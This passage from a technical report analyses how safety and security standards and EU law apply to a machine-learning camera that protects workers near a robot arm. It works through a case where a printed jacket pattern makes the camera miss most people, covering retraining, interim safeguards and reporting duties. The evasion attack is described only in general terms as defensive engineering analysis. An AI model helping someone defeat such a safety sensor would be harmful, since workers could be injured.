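| Part 3, D.2.4 m) | The safety manual of a software element must describe any security measures that its developers implemented |

IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malevolent action but only recommends the detailed analysis. These standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The references to IEC 62443 appear in notes, and Part 2, on hardware, does not mention security.

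Ladkin objects that none of these clauses requires anyone to do anything specific to improve security. He compares them with vulnerabilities that the research institute Chatham House found in nuclear power plants in 2015. Operators had charged their phones from USB ports in the control room, a contractor had loaded malware through a remote maintenance connection, and devices still had their default passwords. He thinks the measures IEC 61508 requires would not have eliminated any of the vulnerabilities Chatham House found. He says the same of IEC 61511, the version for process plants, which requires a security risk assessment and access control but gives no guidance on who should have access.

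The comparison is slightly unfair because IEC 61508 expressly leaves security measures to other standards. Still, a supplier could satisfy the clauses in the table with an analysis and a page in the safety manual, without consulting IEC 62443. That can leave weaknesses like the transport robot's default passwords in place.

The third edition keeps this division. In an earlier draft circulated for comment, IEC went slightly further and called it "essential" to take measures in all relevant lifecycle phases once an assessment had identified a foreseeable security risk. IEC's summary of the final scope omits that sentence. For coordination between the disciplines, both versions refer to IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report that provides a framework for functional safety and security.

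### IEC TS 63074 and the machine builder

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (TS 63074, 2023) identifies which aspects of IEC 62443 matter for a machine's safety-related control system and describes how each of the seven foundational requirements can affect that system. The technical specification also covers wireless communication, remote access, portable devices, the events that should trigger a new security risk assessment, and the flow of information between device supplier, machine builder, integrator and user.

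For the robot cell, this would help the integrator more than the camera's supplier, because the specification excludes the design of devices used in the control system. It also excludes threats that don't affect safety, such as theft of the network, and physical manipulation, such as bypassing a sensor. A worker who hangs a cloth over the lens is therefore outside its scope. A worker in a printed jacket is harder to classify, because he acts deliberately but manipulates neither hardware nor software. None of the countermeasures in the contents list addresses what a sensor detects.

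### A hazard analysis extended with threats

One way to connect the disciplines is to include attackers in the safety analysis. *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* (Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, 2018) tries this on vehicles that carry material in an underground mine. An operator above ground can drive some of them remotely, so work can resume after blasting while dust and gas still make the mine unsafe for people. The paper uses IEC 62443 together with IEC 62061, a machinery standard related to IEC 61508.

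They began with the system definition, which sets the boundary of the analysis. It usually lists equipment and foreseeable misuse. They added people who might interfere, such as staff, subcontractors and hackers, and every interface someone could tamper with. They then repeated the hazard analysis, assuming failures could also result from malice. They assigned each new hazard a SIL under the ordinary safety scheme and drew countermeasures from both safety and security.

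The extended analysis "quite easily" revealed hazards that the original one had missed. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because Hänninen and colleagues give neither the number of new hazards nor an example, the analysis was preliminary, and nobody repeated it independently. The result shows that the method can find additional hazards, but not that it finds most of the important ones.

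Giving these hazards a SIL again raises the problem of intent, because the classification in IEC 62061 takes into account how often a hazard is likely to occur, and for an attack this is a guess about someone's plans. Hänninen and colleagues do it anyway because a certifier needs all safety risks on one scale, but they do not suggest ignoring the security classification. They also recommend recording whether each hazard originates from a failure, an attack or both, so that engineers can choose suitable measures.

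For the camera, the extended system definition would resemble the threat model under Part 4-1 and include anyone who can appear in front of the lens. Writing this down would give a team a reason to test the camera against printed patterns before selling it. The following case assumes the supplier did not run this test.

### A weakness discovered after installation

A supplier has installed 1,000 danger-zone cameras. In each factory, a locked gate blocks access to the arm, and someone bypasses it about once every two years, so the low demand limits apply. The camera misses 0.5% of these entries, and an assessor has accepted it for a SIL 2 function. A researcher then shows that the camera misses 60% of entries by people wearing a jacket with a certain printed pattern, though nobody has been hurt.

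Under Part 4-1 of IEC 62443, the supplier has to receive the report, reproduce the problem, assess it, deal with it and inform customers. The technical requirements of Part 4-2 don't cover the jacket, so the camera could keep its security level even though a way to defeat the camera is publicly known.

Under IEC 61508, the supplier and the factories have to reopen the hazard analysis. After the publication, they can hardly claim that the attack is unforeseeable. The average miss rate, however, barely changes. If one person in 10,000 happens to wear something similar, it becomes

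$$0.9999 \times 0.005 + 0.0001 \times 0.6 \approx 0.506\%,$$

which is still comfortably within the SIL 2 band. The function drops out of the band only if the pattern appears in more than about one entry in 120. Whether it will depends on what people decide to do, and no amount of past data can settle that. A safety engineer who relied on the average alone would see no reason to act.

### What retraining does to the safety evidence

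The obvious repair is to add photographs of people in such jackets, all labelled "person", and train the network again. The effect on the existing evidence varies:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Failure rates of camera, computer and brake | Still valid |
| Reviews and tests of the ordinary program | Still valid if the program is unchanged |
| Qualification of the training framework | Still valid for the same version |
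| Specification of the training data | Needs the new patterns and another review |
| Stop threshold | Has to be set again |
| Execution time | Probably similar for the same network structure, but needs checking |
| Measured miss rate | Applies only to the old network |
| Failure-free operating hours | Start again from zero |

How long this takes depends on the demand mode. In low demand mode, the supplier could stage 2,000 entries and accept the new network if it misses at most 12. Passing would support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, provided enough different people take part. A network with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have a 79% chance of passing. A team could run the test in about a week. In high demand mode, a supplier who depended on failure-free hours could not repair the network quickly.

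The new network may also be worse at its normal task. Suppose it misses only 5% of people in the patterned jacket but 0.7% of everyone else, up from 0.5%. If the pattern appears in a share $q$ of entries, the new version has the lower average only when

$$0.007 + 0.043\,q < 0.005 + 0.595\,q,$$

which means in more than about one entry in 276. Below that share, a safety engineer who compares averages would keep the old network and a security engineer would replace it. Both versions remain in the SIL 2 band, so the supplier can defend the update here. If ordinary misses had risen above 1%, the update would have cost the function its SIL.

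The researcher or an attacker can now look for a pattern that defeats the new version. Each round would require another set of tests, and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### Interim measures

Until the new version is ready, the factories need protection that does not depend on the network.

| Measure | For safety | Against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain that cuts the arm's power | Detects people whatever the camera outputs, but needs its own assessment | A printed jacket still interrupts the beams |
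| Separately assured limit on the arm's speed | A miss no longer causes injury | Leaves him little to gain except slower production |
| Second lock on the gate | Reduces the number of entries | Keeps outsiders out, but not staff with a key |
| Higher score required for "clear" | Changes a validated setting and adds false alarms | Fails if the pattern produces an even higher score |
| Switching the arm off | Removes the hazard | Lets anyone with a new pattern halt production |

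The light curtain and the speed limit satisfy both disciplines best, because they change no weights and work whether a miss is accidental or deliberate. They are still modifications, so someone has to check that they create no new hazard. The supplier should also warn every customer of the weakness and the conditions under which it occurs, but publishing a printable copy of the pattern would add nothing to the warning.

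An accident during this period would be hard to explain. If the arm injures someone in a patterned shirt, an attacker may have given them the shirt, or they may have bought it themselves. BSI points out that faults and attacks can produce the same symptoms, and advises investigators to pursue fault, failure and malice in parallel and to respond without waiting to establish the cause. The factory would therefore put the curtain in place before finding out where the shirt came from.

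### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law brings safety and security together more directly than the two standards do. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements that machines must meet before sale in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027. A correction changed the date from 14 January (IBF Solutions, *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*).

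Its section on corruption requires manufacturers to identify software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The camera's weights fall under this wording whether or not they count as software. The machine must also show which safety software is installed and collect evidence of any intervention in it, legitimate or not. Records of the versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years, and these would include the retrained network.

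Where appropriate to the risks, a separate section requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". This requirement may cover the printed jacket better than the rules on corruption do, because the jacket corrupts no data. It is less clear whether an employee who fools his own factory's camera is a third party.

The rules for learned safety components depend heavily on the term "self-evolving behaviour". According to a European Parliament summary, safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour need third-party assessment; the manufacturer cannot simply declare that they comply. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the Regulation does not define the term. The law firm Gowling WLG concludes in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that any machinery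 that uses machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body, an officially designated assessor.

On that reading, the danger-zone camera needs such an assessment. The narrower reading exempts the camera, because its behaviour stops evolving when the supplier freezes the weights. That reading fits the wording better, since "self-evolving" would add nothing if every use of machine learning qualified. But a supplier who wrongly relies on it would have sold cameras without a compulsory assessment, so planning for one is prudent.

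The classification matters because control systems with self-evolving behaviour must keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Storing images of every entry, at the 1.5 GB a day estimated earlier, would take about 550 GB. The Regulation does not require images. A record of scores and times would be far smaller and reveal less about the workers, but it would be less useful for explaining a miss.

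The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), largely removes machinery from the direct application of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, gives vision systems that detect humans as an example of the AI affected. Until the new requirements have their own harmonised standards, manufacturers can use standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they comply.

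Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the removal "so concerning" because AI increasingly performs functions on which workers' lives depend. EUROGIP more neutrally describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them, and says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The delay alone reduces protection only slightly, since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, notes that the date matches the start of the AI Act's own high-risk rules.

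For up to about 18 months from January 2027, the general rules on malicious attempts and corruption will therefore apply to the camera, but the detailed rules on AI may not. The Cyber Resilience Act fills part of this gap. According to Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*, the Act's duties to report incidents and vulnerabilities start in September 2026, and full compliance is required by 11 December 2027. So a supplier who learns of the printed jacket in 2027 may have to report it well before the law specifies in detail how well the camera must recognise the person wearing it.
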